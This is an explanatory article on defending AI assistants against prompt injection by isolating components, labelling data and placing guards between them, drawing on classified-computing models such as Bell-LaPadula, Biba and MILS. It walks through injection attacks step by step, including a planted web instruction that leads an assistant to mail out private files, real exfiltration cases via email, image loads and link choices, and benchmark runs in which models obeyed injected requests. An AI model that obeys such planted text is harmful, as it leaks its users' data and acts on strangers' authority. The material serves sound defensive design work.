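# Separating an AI assistant's components for security: isolation, permissions and provenance

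## Why an assistant that reads everything in one context is hard to secure

An AI assistant combines a large language model with ordinary software that lets the model do things for a user, such as search the web, open files, recall earlier conversations and send mail. In the usual design, text written by strangers reaches the model in the same form as text written by the user, and the model can use the user's permissions whichever it follows. Separating the assistant's components responds to this weakness by running those functions as isolated parts, granting each part only the permissions its job requires, and recording where every piece of data came from. The approach borrows much from older computer systems for classified information, with their levels, compartments and guards.

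### How everything ends up in one context

A language model by itself only continues text, computing likely next tokens (words or fragments of words) one after another. It cannot open a file. The surrounding software gives it that ability through tools, which are functions such as "search" or "send mail" that the model can invoke by writing a request in an agreed format. The software runs the requested function, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a reply for the user.

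A component is a part of the assistant with one job. A typical assistant has at least five: web search, file access, memory (notes that persist from one session to the next), the conversation with the user, and outward actions such as sending mail or paying a bill. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list similar components in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They warn that every component gives attackers another way in. One of their examples is web search, which can insert outside text into the model's context.

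The context is all the text that the software hands to the model at one moment, from whatever source. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the assistant's next action as

*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Trₜ₋₁*, *Mₜ* )

where *f* is the language model, *p* the user's request, *Tr* the record of every earlier action with the result it returned, and *M* the memory. The tilde means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution. Their running example is a cooking assistant whose user wants a healthy recipe and the ingredients for it. By the time the assistant puts tofu in the shopping cart, its context may hold the user's request, dietary restrictions from earlier conversations, the contents of the pantry and text from recipe blogs.

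An assistant's inputs can be described as separate variables, and Siu and colleagues sort their sources into authenticated and unauthenticated ones, but the model receives all the inputs as a single sequence. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens". Developers put markers between the sections, and training teaches models to respect them, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence.

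### From web page to leaked file

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test in which Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI assistants, most of them invisible to a human visitor. One instruction was to email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address. Software that prepares a page for a model usually keeps the text and ignores the styling, so white text on a white background reaches the model as ordinary text. Two of the instructions, in a code comment and an image description, were lost during this step. The other four reached the model looking no different from the collection days.

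If an instruction of that sort reaches an assistant that runs search, files and mail in one loop, and the model follows it, events unfold as follows.

1. The user asks when the council collects the bins. The request enters the context.
2. The model asks for a web search. The software fetches the page, reduces it to text and appends that text, planted passage included.
3. The software calls the model again. The model treats the planted passage as an instruction and asks to open a private file.
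4. The software checks whether the assistant may open files. It may, because the user allowed it, so the file's contents enter the context too.
5. The model asks to send a message containing those contents to an address from the web page. The user allowed mail as well, and the software sends it.
6. The model tells the user which day the bins go out.

No component malfunctioned, and no permission check failed. This attack is a prompt injection, meaning text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls an injection direct when the user types the hostile text and indirect when someone else leaves it in content the assistant later processes, as with the bins.

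Attackers have done this to real products. In the 2025 EchoLeak case, cited in the UT Austin slides, a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out files. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports a researcher's demonstration that summarising a web page could make the assistant Grok send a user's personal data to an attacker's web address. That leak needed no mail component, because fetching an address can itself carry data out. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

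Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who may learn a piece of data, from integrity, which concerns how far the data's source should be trusted to influence actions. Siu and colleagues count leaking one user's data to another as a confidentiality violation, and obeying a command from an unauthorised source as an integrity violation. The leaked file involves both, because the web page gained influence it should never have had (step 3) before private data left (step 5). A designer can therefore stop the attack at either point. Integrity can also fail alone. Another of Saxton's planted instructions asked the assistant to say that a £52 subscription was free, which would require no tools and expose no secret.

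### The confusable deputy

Programmers have dealt with confusion between data and instructions before. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database query into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which executes it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the site sends the structure of the query and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

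In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals not to expect a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. David C argues that a database has instructions, which the engine performs, and data, which it stores or looks up, while a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far and makes no such distinction. If a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text asking for approval, both passages influence the prediction in the same way. Detecting attacks, training models to favour the developer's instructions and marking untrusted passages are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

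David C proposes a different comparison, to the confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example. A company gives its AI procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent carried out each action under its own identity.

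In conventional software, a programmer can fix a confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority is behind each request. A model cannot reliably make that check, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should therefore assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and estimate the damage as though the attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. They should put most of their protective effort into deterministic safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant with the council page in context would have the privileges of an anonymous web author, so the software would refuse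 the file at step 4. David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Because of how these models work, they can't guarantee resistance to prompt injection, but their failure rate has dropped a long way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against automatically generated attacks in direct chat, with higher rates when the attack arrives through tools and outside content. One failure in 2,000 is good for a chatbot, but an attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages for almost nothing and may need only one success. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

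### Three places to put a defence

Researchers sort defences by where they intervene. Model-level defences change the model, usually by training it further on examples where the right response is to ignore an instruction inside retrieved text. Input-level defences change the model's context instead. Peters-Gill and colleagues list several: a separate filtering model that removes suspicious instructions, a prompt that repeats the user's task after the untrusted passage, and "spotlighting", which marks or encodes outside text so that its origin stands out. System-level defences constrain the software around the model by dividing privileges between components, tracking where data came from and checking each tool call against a policy. In one such design, one model plans without access to the web page, while another reads the page but cannot call tools.

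Separating components belongs to this last kind, and the case for it is that it limits the damage after a mistake. Training and filtering generally depend on some model responding correctly to the hostile text, and Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that neither provides hard security guarantees. A mail component that has no access to private files cannot leak them, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model that calls it.

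Filters also have trouble with instructions that the user wants the assistant to follow. In one task that *AutoDojo* (2026) reproduces from an earlier benchmark, a user asks the assistant to carry out every item on a to-do list at a web address. A filter that strips all instructions from web text would make that request impossible. The to-do list differs from the poisoned council page because the user authorised its instructions, and a filter may not be able to tell that from the wording.

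System-level defences do not remove the need for judgement. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues support these defences in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), but argue that fixed rules cannot settle every case. In their example, a coding assistant reads online advice to install a package that looks relevant to the task but is malicious. People also install such packages by mistake. They would still let models make some security decisions, provided the model sees only narrow, structured material and never the raw outside text. This also makes work on the model easier, because it has to resist manipulation in only one small task.

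### How researchers measure a defence

Many of the published numbers for comparing these designs come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Xiang and colleagues describe as the most popular benchmark in the field. It has four simulated settings with working tools and 97 legitimate tasks, and it pairs every task with every attack goal in the same setting. In the banking setting, for instance, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The benchmark plants the attack text in something the assistant has to read for its task. A program then inspects the accounts, inboxes and calendars to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the assistant might also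 fool the judge.

| Setting | Legitimate tasks | Attack goals, 2024 | Attack goals, version 1.2.1 | Test cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 35 | 949 |

The first release of AgentDojo had 629 test cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, which *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down by setting. They cover 35 attack goals, and the eight goals added since the first release are all in the workspace setting. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy in the US government's data catalogue, contributed new workspace goals about stealing data in bulk.

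Two measures summarise a run of the benchmark. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completes, and researchers measure it with and without an attack. Both measures are needed because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. On Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a system-level defence reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.0%. The assistants also completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. Definitions vary slightly between papers. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task under attack as solved only if the attack had no side effects, whereas in *SecOPD* one run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

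In 2024 the best assistants completed fewer than 66% of the AgentDojo benchmark's tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded against them in fewer than 25% of cases. Current models almost always resist the benchmark's original attack text, but this is limited evidence that they would resist other attacks. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran three recent models four times on each of ten AgentDojo tasks. The original attack, a message posing as the user, failed in all 40 runs of each model. They then replaced it with a plausible request from someone involved in the task, such as a friend who is owed a refund and asks for the money to go to a sister's account. The models complied in 34, 24 and 24 of 40 runs.

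Ten tasks make a small sample, and the instructions barred the models from asking the user for confirmation, which is the obvious response to a changed account number. Some such requests would also be legitimate in real life. Still, the result fits OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through believable stories. An attack success rate of zero covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and built AgentDojo so that others could add attacks designed against a particular defence.

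The utility figure can also overstate how useful a design is. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan or permissions after seeing what it finds, so a system that cannot adapt loses little utility on the benchmark but may lose a great deal in everyday work.

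## What computing for classified information supplies: levels, compartments, separation and guards

In the 1960s the US armed forces kept computers for different levels of secrecy apart. Paul Karger, who worked for the Air Force, described how more than a dozen times a day he would log off a Confidential system, walk across a yard to another hut, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret system. One shared machine would have been far more convenient, but a hostile program on it might copy secrets from one level to another. The designers who took on this problem assumed that any program could act against the interests of the person who ran it, which is also a prudent assumption about a language model that has just read an untrusted web page.

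### Levels, compartments and two rules

US government documents carry a level (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), and people hold clearances on the same scale. A document may also belong to one or more compartments, which are categories of information open only to people who need them, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read the file on a particular intelligence agent.

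In 1973, David Bell and Len LaPadula turned this practice into two rules for computers. A program may not read data above its own level (no reading up), and it may not write data to a lower level (no writing down). The second rule was their main innovation, and they meant it to stop Trojan horses, which are programs that look useful but contain hostile code. If an administrator with Secret clearance runs one, it can read Secret files, but it cannot copy them to a lower level where its uncleared author could read them.

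Compartments make the comparison slightly more complicated. A label is then a pair (*ℓ*, *C*), where *ℓ* is the level as a number and *C* the set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

(*ℓ₁*, *C₁*) dominates (*ℓ₂*, *C₂*) if *ℓ₁* ≥ *ℓ₂* and *C₂* ⊆ *C₁*

A program may read a file whose label its own label dominates, and may write to a file whose label dominates its own. Data that mixes two sources gets the lowest label that dominates both:

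(max(*ℓ₁*, *ℓ₂*), *C₁* ∪ *C₂*)

Suppose an assistant uses the levels Public (0), Internal (1), Confidential (2) and Restricted (3). A hospital letter has the label (2, {medical}) and a client's contract has (3, {work}). Neither label dominates the other, because the letter's level is too low and the contract lacks the medical compartment. A summary of both gets (3, {medical, work}). The assistant may send the contract to a work mailbox labelled (3, {work}), but not the summary, because the mailbox's label lacks the medical compartment.

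In the attack through the council's web page, these rules would let the assistant read the page and then the private file. They would block the message to the attacker, because a stranger's address is Public and the context is no longer Public once the assistant has read the private file. They would also stop the user from mailing the file to an accountant, unless someone authorises a release, which is a deliberate exception that lets private data out. The two rules do not specify who may grant exceptions. The computer scientist John McLean showed this with an imaginary System Z, which obeys both rules but lets users ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily. Bell objected that changing a label was not a legitimate operation, and McLean replied that nothing in the rules excluded it.

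### The same rules upside down

Ken Biba reversed the rules in 1975 to protect integrity. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. On a heart monitor, for instance, ordinary users can read the calibration settings, but only a technician can change them.

| | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | Confidentiality | Integrity |
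| A program may read | Its own level or lower | Its own level or higher |
| A program may write to | Its own level or higher | Its own level or lower |
| Level of mixed data | The highest of the sources | The lowest of the sources |

Under Biba's strict rule, an assistant acting with its user's authority could not read the council page. A looser version allows the reading but lowers the program to the level of whatever it has read. If sending mail in the user's name counts as writing to something more trusted, the assistant can no longer do it after opening the page, even if the message contains nothing secret. Willison and Bista's rule of thumb, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it processes, works similarly but is stricter than Biba because it also removes access to private files.

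Since Vista, Windows has given programs and files integrity levels, and the browser runs at Low. Hostile code that gets in through the browser can't alter most files, but by default it can still read and steal them. Bell-LaPadula has the opposite gap. It would not stop the planted claim about the £52 subscription, because no secret has moved. A designer who wants to prevent both leaks and tampering needs confidentiality labels as well as integrity labels.

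### Small checks and separate parts

In a 1972 study for the US government, James Anderson introduced the reference monitor, a check that sits outside a program and must approve every access the program makes. The program must not be able to alter the monitor, which should also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In an assistant, the code that decides whether to open a file could meet this standard, but an instruction in the prompt to keep files private could not, because it works only if the model follows it.

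Early secure systems put the Bell-LaPadula rules into the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, and applied them to everything. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) illustrates the resulting problem with a printer queue. The program that manages the queue has to run at the highest level to read every job, but then it can't delete a finished Confidential job, because deleting counts as writing to a lower level. Designers therefore exempted the program from the rule, and did the same for backup and network software. Every exempt program, or "trusted process", was another place where secrets could leak, and the existing theory gave no way to prove that it was safe.

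Rushby thought it was a mistake to impose one policy on components with different jobs. He proposed designing the system as though each component had its own computer, connected to the others by a few known wires. If users share only a file server, for instance, only that server has to handle several security levels and have its program verified. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on a single processor. It runs each component in an environment indistinguishable from a machine of its own, carries data along the permitted channels and enforces no other policy. A working separation kernel from Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment used about 5,000 words of memory.

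Rushby also proposed a way to prove that a kernel has no hidden channels. In software, two components communicate through an object that one writes and the other reads. Giving each component its own copy of the object cuts that channel. If the components are then completely isolated from each other, they had no channels other than those cut.

Another of Rushby's examples resembles an assistant that handles private files and also uses the internet. An encryption device has a "red" side, which receives readable messages, and a "black" side, which puts them on the network. Messages pass from red to black through encryption hardware, but the two sides must also exchange addressing information unencrypted. The red software is too big to verify, so a small program called the censor checks that anything sent unencrypted looks like addressing information. The red side might still hide a little data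 in that information, and Rushby aimed to reduce this leak to an acceptable rate.

Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) developed the separation kernel into an architecture. Components in the same security domain can exchange data, and anything that crosses between domains must go through a trustworthy monitor. The monitor needs four properties:

- **Non-bypassable:** no component can find another route around it.
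- **Evaluatable:** it is small and simple enough for evaluators to establish that it works.
- **Always invoked:** it checks every message, including those after the first.
- **Tamperproof:** nobody can change its code, settings or data without authority.

Suppliers were supposed to sell certified parts that others could assemble. Rushby, in *Component Security Integration*, conceded that it was not clear how certified parts would make a certified system. A classic example shows why they might not. A device combines two secret inputs, *H₁* and *H₂*, with a random key *R*. It publishes *L* = *H₁* ⊕ *H₂* ⊕ *R* and sends *R* to a secret output. The ⊕ operation cancels any value combined with itself. By itself the device is perfectly secure. But if someone connects the secret output to the second input, *H₂* equals *R*, so the two cancel and the device publishes *H₁*.

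Rushby (2021), in *Separation and Integration in MILS*, bases confidence in a system on both its components and a "policy architecture", a plan of which components may communicate and in which direction. The US National Security Agency came to a similar view and withdrew its own standard for separation kernels in 2011, four years after publishing it, because a kernel's conformance to it gave too little assurance about the larger system.

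The monitor between two domains is often a guard, a trusted device or program that inspects what crosses. The ACCAT Guard, which Rushby describes, let messages into the more secret system freely but showed every outgoing message to a human officer, who decided whether to declassify it. If data only has to move up to the more secret system, a one-way link called a data diode can carry it without an officer. However, reliable transmission needs acknowledgements, which travel back down. The US Naval Research Laboratory's version, the Pump, buffers them and randomises their timing so that hostile software on the secret side can signal very little through them.

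### How multilevel systems fared

The US Department of Defense spent several billion dollars on research into multilevel security between about 1980 and 2005. Few of the resulting systems are in use. They needed special administration and elaborate evaluation, and most ordinary applications had to be rewritten to run on them. The Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a stores system for 80 bases, with one database for items such as boot polish and another for nuclear weapons. By the end, nearly all the secret material consisted of manuals that no longer changed, so the RAF stored it on a CD in a locked safe.

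As hardware became cheaper, governments mostly went back to separate machines. The US military has one network for Secret material and another for Top Secret, each built largely from standard equipment, with diodes and guards at the connections. This arrangement now includes commercial AI models. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon approved eight companies' models for its Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and its Impact Level 7 networks.

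Covert channels, which send information through something that nobody designed for communication, were a more technical disappointment. For example, a program with access to secrets can speed up its processor to signal a 1 and slow it down to signal a 0. A program at a lower level can watch these changes and receive some tens of bits per second. In ordinary operating systems, the best that developers have consistently managed is to limit such leaks to about one bit per second. At that rate, a satellite photograph would take too long to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than five minutes.

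Labels also became more restrictive over time. Since a program takes on the label of everything it reads and passes that label to everything it writes, files collected compartments until no single person could open them. Administrators then added the affected software to the trusted exceptions, which grew to cover an uncomfortably large share of the operating system. The rules also hindered useful work, such as building a search engine across all of an agency's compartments. The US relaxed many of them after the attacks of September 2001 so that agencies could share more, and one consequence was Edward Snowden's disclosures. A personal assistant also has to search across its owner's compartments, so its designer faces the same trade-off between sharing information and protecting it.

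### A classification ladder on a personal assistant

Metere's *enclawed* (2026) applies these ideas most literally, adapting the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw for regulated industries. Every label has a rank, a set of compartments and a set of caveats about who may receive the data. An organisation chooses one of five ready-made ladders of ranks or writes its own. The healthcare ladder runs from Public and Internal through two grades of health information to embargoed research. The same dominance test works for every ladder because it only compares numbers and sets.

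Metere chose Bell-LaPadula because disclosure is the main risk in these industries, and left Biba for future work. The labels therefore do not stop a hostile public document from influencing the assistant. To counter injection, enclawed tightly limits where data can go and does some cleaning of incoming text, though Metere does not present the cleaning as a complete defence. The strict version runs its models locally and blocks connections to the public internet, which would stop the mail to the attacker but also prevent the assistant from looking up the bin collection. Metere also assumes a single user with the organisation's highest clearance, so the rule against reading up would rarely block anything.

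The MILS properties are a useful test of the design. The code that restricts network connections runs inside the assistant's own process, and Metere acknowledges that native code, or an outside program that the assistant launches, can bypass it. An organisation has to add operating-system controls to make the check non-bypassable. Tampering was also possible during development, when an extension could replace the network check with its own function and other code could add compartments to a supposedly frozen label. Metere fixed both faults, and all 356 of the framework's tests pass. Those tests exercise the framework's code and do not measure attack success rate or utility for an assistant running on it. Organisations must also supply their own login system and accredited guard.

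### Giving a model only what its user may see

Another approach restricts the documents a model can retrieve, without changing the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) was an early proposal to combine this with NATO's classification levels. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes how companies do it for US defence and intelligence agencies. An analyst working on Iraq can ask about warships in the Persian Gulf, and the system answers from classified reports in a collection limited to that analyst's clearance. A question about agents in China returns nothing, because the collection holds no such documents.

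The permission check has to come before the text reaches the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that systems which fetch passages first and check permissions afterwards expose unauthorised material in 86.1% of basic queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested checking permissions before the search ranks its results. None of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item, whereas unrestricted retrieval put at least one into 82% of its contexts. The restricted search also found more of the relevant items that users were entitled to see, presumably because forbidden ones no longer took up places in the results. Filtering after ranking also let nothing forbidden through, but each history contained only eight distracting items, and a larger number could have crowded out the permitted ones.

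An attacker also shouldn't be able to change the check's result by rewording a request. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses a deterministic gate that bases its decision on the user's role and relationship to the data, and never processes the text of the request.

All of these controls depend on accurate labels, which many archives lack. In *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, Lee reports on a 2026 panel about the US Department of Energy's laboratories, whose plan has three tiers: a sealed vault, a "reference librarian" that checks authorisation, and a "scholar", the AI, which works only with what the librarian provides. Lee, who works for a contractor, considers the design sound but the archives unready, because decades of files have inconsistent tags or none, and laboratories interpret the classification guidance differently. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*,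 some retrieval defences remain vulnerable when only 5% to 10% of document labels are wrong. The Pentagon hopes AI can help with labelling, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial. But if a model assigns the labels, a deterministic gate will also enforce any that are wrong.

Even perfect classification labels would not prevent prompt injection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant instructions in a document of low classification, which any user's assistant may read. Multilevel systems had this weakness from the start. In 1983 Fred Cohen spent eight hours writing a virus that penetrated a system people had believed secure, and the Bell-LaPadula model does not stop a virus from copying itself to higher classification levels.

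### Where the comparison with files breaks down

Clearance-based retrieval protects secrets only if the model did not already learn them in training. According to The Decoder, models on classified networks had been allowed to read secret data but not train on it, and the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train models on it as well. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that these models would be separate versions for military use. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window."

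A folder can hold a Secret file and a Confidential one under separate labels, but training adjusts the same numbers, the model's weights, in response to every document. Afterwards, nobody can identify which part of the weights came from a given compartment. In Bell-LaPadula's terms, training is a program that reads all the documents and writes one file. The weights should therefore get the combined label of all the training data, and only people cleared for all of it should use the model.

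The obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each access level, which *DOMBA* (2024) calls a basic approach. Adding compartments could require far more models, since four levels and ten compartments give 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 possible labels. *DOMBA* instead trains two models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions in a way that favours words to which both assign a high probability, so a secret that only one model learned should rarely appear in the output. This works only if the data can be split into parts that share no sensitive information. The combined model would presumably also withhold much of that information from users authorised to see it. "Permissioned LLMs", which *Privacy Conductor* mentions, add a small set of extra weights for each access domain. This restores something like compartments, provided the shared weights contain no secrets.

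Most personal assistants run on general models that have not been trained on their owners' files, so the context is a bigger problem than the training data. A printer server can hold jobs from several security levels and print each under the right heading, and an evaluator can check the code that keeps them apart. Nobody can check a language model this way, because any word of its output may depend on any word of its context. The only safe label for the output is therefore one that combines the labels of all the inputs. *LLM Censorship* (2023) accordingly gives each model a single security level, which governs both what the model may read and who may use it.

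Under that rule, if an assistant's single context contains a restricted file and a stranger's web page, everything the model writes afterwards is as secret as the file and as untrustworthy as the page. The assistant may not send its answer to anyone outside or act on it. Labels drifted upwards over years in multilevel systems, but here they reach the top in a single step. Some agent programs reduce the problem by labelling individual values outside the model, but whatever passes through the model together still comes out with one label.

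A large language model is not evaluatable by MILS standards, so it should be treated as an untrusted component, with its own small context and a guard between it and anything with a different label. Guards have not always been fully verifiable either, since the ACCAT Guard relied on an officer's judgement. But the officer saw one message at a time, and the sender could not change the officer's orders.

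## Listing the components and deciding where the boundaries go

A designer has to list the components and what each one can reach before giving each its own context and putting guards between them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends examining the components one at a time, because threats are easier to work out for a single component than for a whole system.

### Taking the inventory

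1. List everything the assistant can do, and split any tool that does several jobs. Reading mail and sending mail are separate components, because any stranger can write to an inbox.
2. For each component, record whether it takes in untrusted content, whether it reaches private data, and whether it can send or change something outside the assistant.
3. Beside each "yes", note who can write the content, which data the component reaches, where it can send things, and whether anyone can undo the effect.
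4. Trace the routes from private data to the outside, and from untrusted content to actions.
5. Close the routes that the work does not need, and limit what can pass along the others.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong without the first step. A single GitHub tool could read private code, publish changes, and read public bug reports, which anyone may file. An inventory that listed GitHub as one component would group all three abilities together, leaving no place for a boundary between them.

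Suppose a user tells a personal assistant, "Compare the venue contract in my files with the cancellation terms on the venue's website and email Dana what changed." The inventory might look like this.

| Component | Takes in untrusted content? | Reaches private data? | Sends or changes something outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and page fetching | Yes: the venue's site and any other page | No | Yes: each request can carry data in its address |
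| File access, read-only | Sometimes: the venue may have written the contract | Yes: the contract and every other file | No |
| Memory | Sometimes: notes made from earlier web pages | Yes: facts about the user | No, but a note can affect later sessions |
| Conversation | Sometimes: text the user pasted in | Yes: whatever the user has told the assistant | Yes, if the chat window loads images from the web |
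| Sending mail | Not by itself | Only the address book | Yes |

The last column is the easiest to get wrong. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes several products whose makers had restricted the obvious ways for data to leave but missed another. In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images stored on outside servers. When the user opened a message, the request for the image carried data to the attacker.

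Anthropic had limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages the tool had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, city and employer by choosing which links to follow. The details came from Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic has since removed the exception. A designer should therefore fill in the column by asking which network requests a component can cause, including any made later when somebody opens its output.

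OpenAI's guide has useful terms for the third step. An agent's reachable surface is all the data, actions and destinations available to it. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can do before someone or something else makes an independent decision. With no boundaries, the maximum completed effect of the venue request is emailing any of the user's files to a stranger.

### Counting the routes out

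If all the components share one context, every private store has a route to every outward channel. The venue assistant has three stores (files, memory and conversation) and two channels (mail and web requests, including requests for images), so there are 3 × 2 = 6 routes. Adding a private calendar and a payment tool would raise the number to 4 × 3 = 12. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes this situation in assistants that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw. Every stage runs with the full privileges of the user who started the program, so there is no internal boundary to contain a fault in one component.

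The venue task needs only two of the six routes. The comparison has to go from the files to the mail component. The venue's name also has to go from the files to the web component, because the user wrote only "the venue" and the name is in the contract. The second route is easy to overlook without tracing the request step by step.

| Private store | To mail | To web requests |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The comparison, addressed to Dana | The venue's name |
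| Memory | Closed | Closed |
| Conversation | Closed | Closed |

In this arrangement, the file component opens only the contract. A reader model, which processes untrusted content and cannot call tools, gets the contract and the web page and writes the comparison. The user's request determines who receives the email, but no other text from the conversation goes into the email. Separate processes or accounts can block the data routes that this arrangement does not allow.

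The open routes still need limits, and Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, show how to calculate one. In their example, a private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access, while a researcher agent can search the web but has none of the project's files. They communicate only by mail. If everything the private agent sends fits in a fixed *k* bytes, then

*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits

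where *S* is the private source, *E* everything the researcher sends out and *Z* the public information. The left side measures how much an observer of the researcher's traffic could learn about the source. It cannot exceed the size of the private agent's messages, however many searches the researcher makes. The bound assumes that nothing else passes between the two agents, including through the timing or number of messages, and L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

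A 40-byte field for the venue's name can hold 320 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Restricting the file component to reading the contract therefore matters more than limiting the field's length. If the component has read nothing else, the worst it can leak is part of a contract that the venue already has.

Eisenach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to incoming hostile instructions. A program gives an untrusted page to a fresh model with no permissions, asks one question, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The page can still cause a wrong answer, but its influence on the main agent is limited to log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per question. Dana needs more than a one-word answer, so the venue's website will have more influence and could falsify the comparison. If the email can contain images, the website could also insert one whose address carries contract terms to a third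 party, as in the Copilot case. Sending the email as plain text without links would prevent that leak.

### Which abilities may share a context

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an assistant with all three into sending them its user's data, and Willison advises never combining all three. This rule allows any two. The reader model in the venue task has private data and untrusted content, but no way to send anything.

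Willison thinks outward communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answer. The restriction also makes the product less useful, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk.

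The trifecta covers only theft. If an assistant has no private data but can cancel bookings, a hostile web page could make it cancel one without breaking the rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this by widening the third ability. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
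- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Meta adapted the idea from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser. Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) quotes the guideline, which allows programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. An agent that needs all three of Meta's properties within one session must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

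Each permitted pair suits a different product. Meta's travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's details (A and B), so it has to ask the user before booking anything and can't visit web addresses it constructed itself. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms (A and C), but its browser has none of the user's logged-in sessions. A coding agent that changes a company's live systems (B and C) reads only material from vetted authors.

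An agent can also switch pairs during a session. It might research on the open internet, then permanently turn off outside communication before opening internal files. This nearly works for the venue task, but the assistant has to open the contract to learn which site to visit, unless the user names it. Sending the email to Dana would also require turning communication back on, but Meta accepts an agent with A and B if it can write only to trusted recipients or if a person checks its drafts first.

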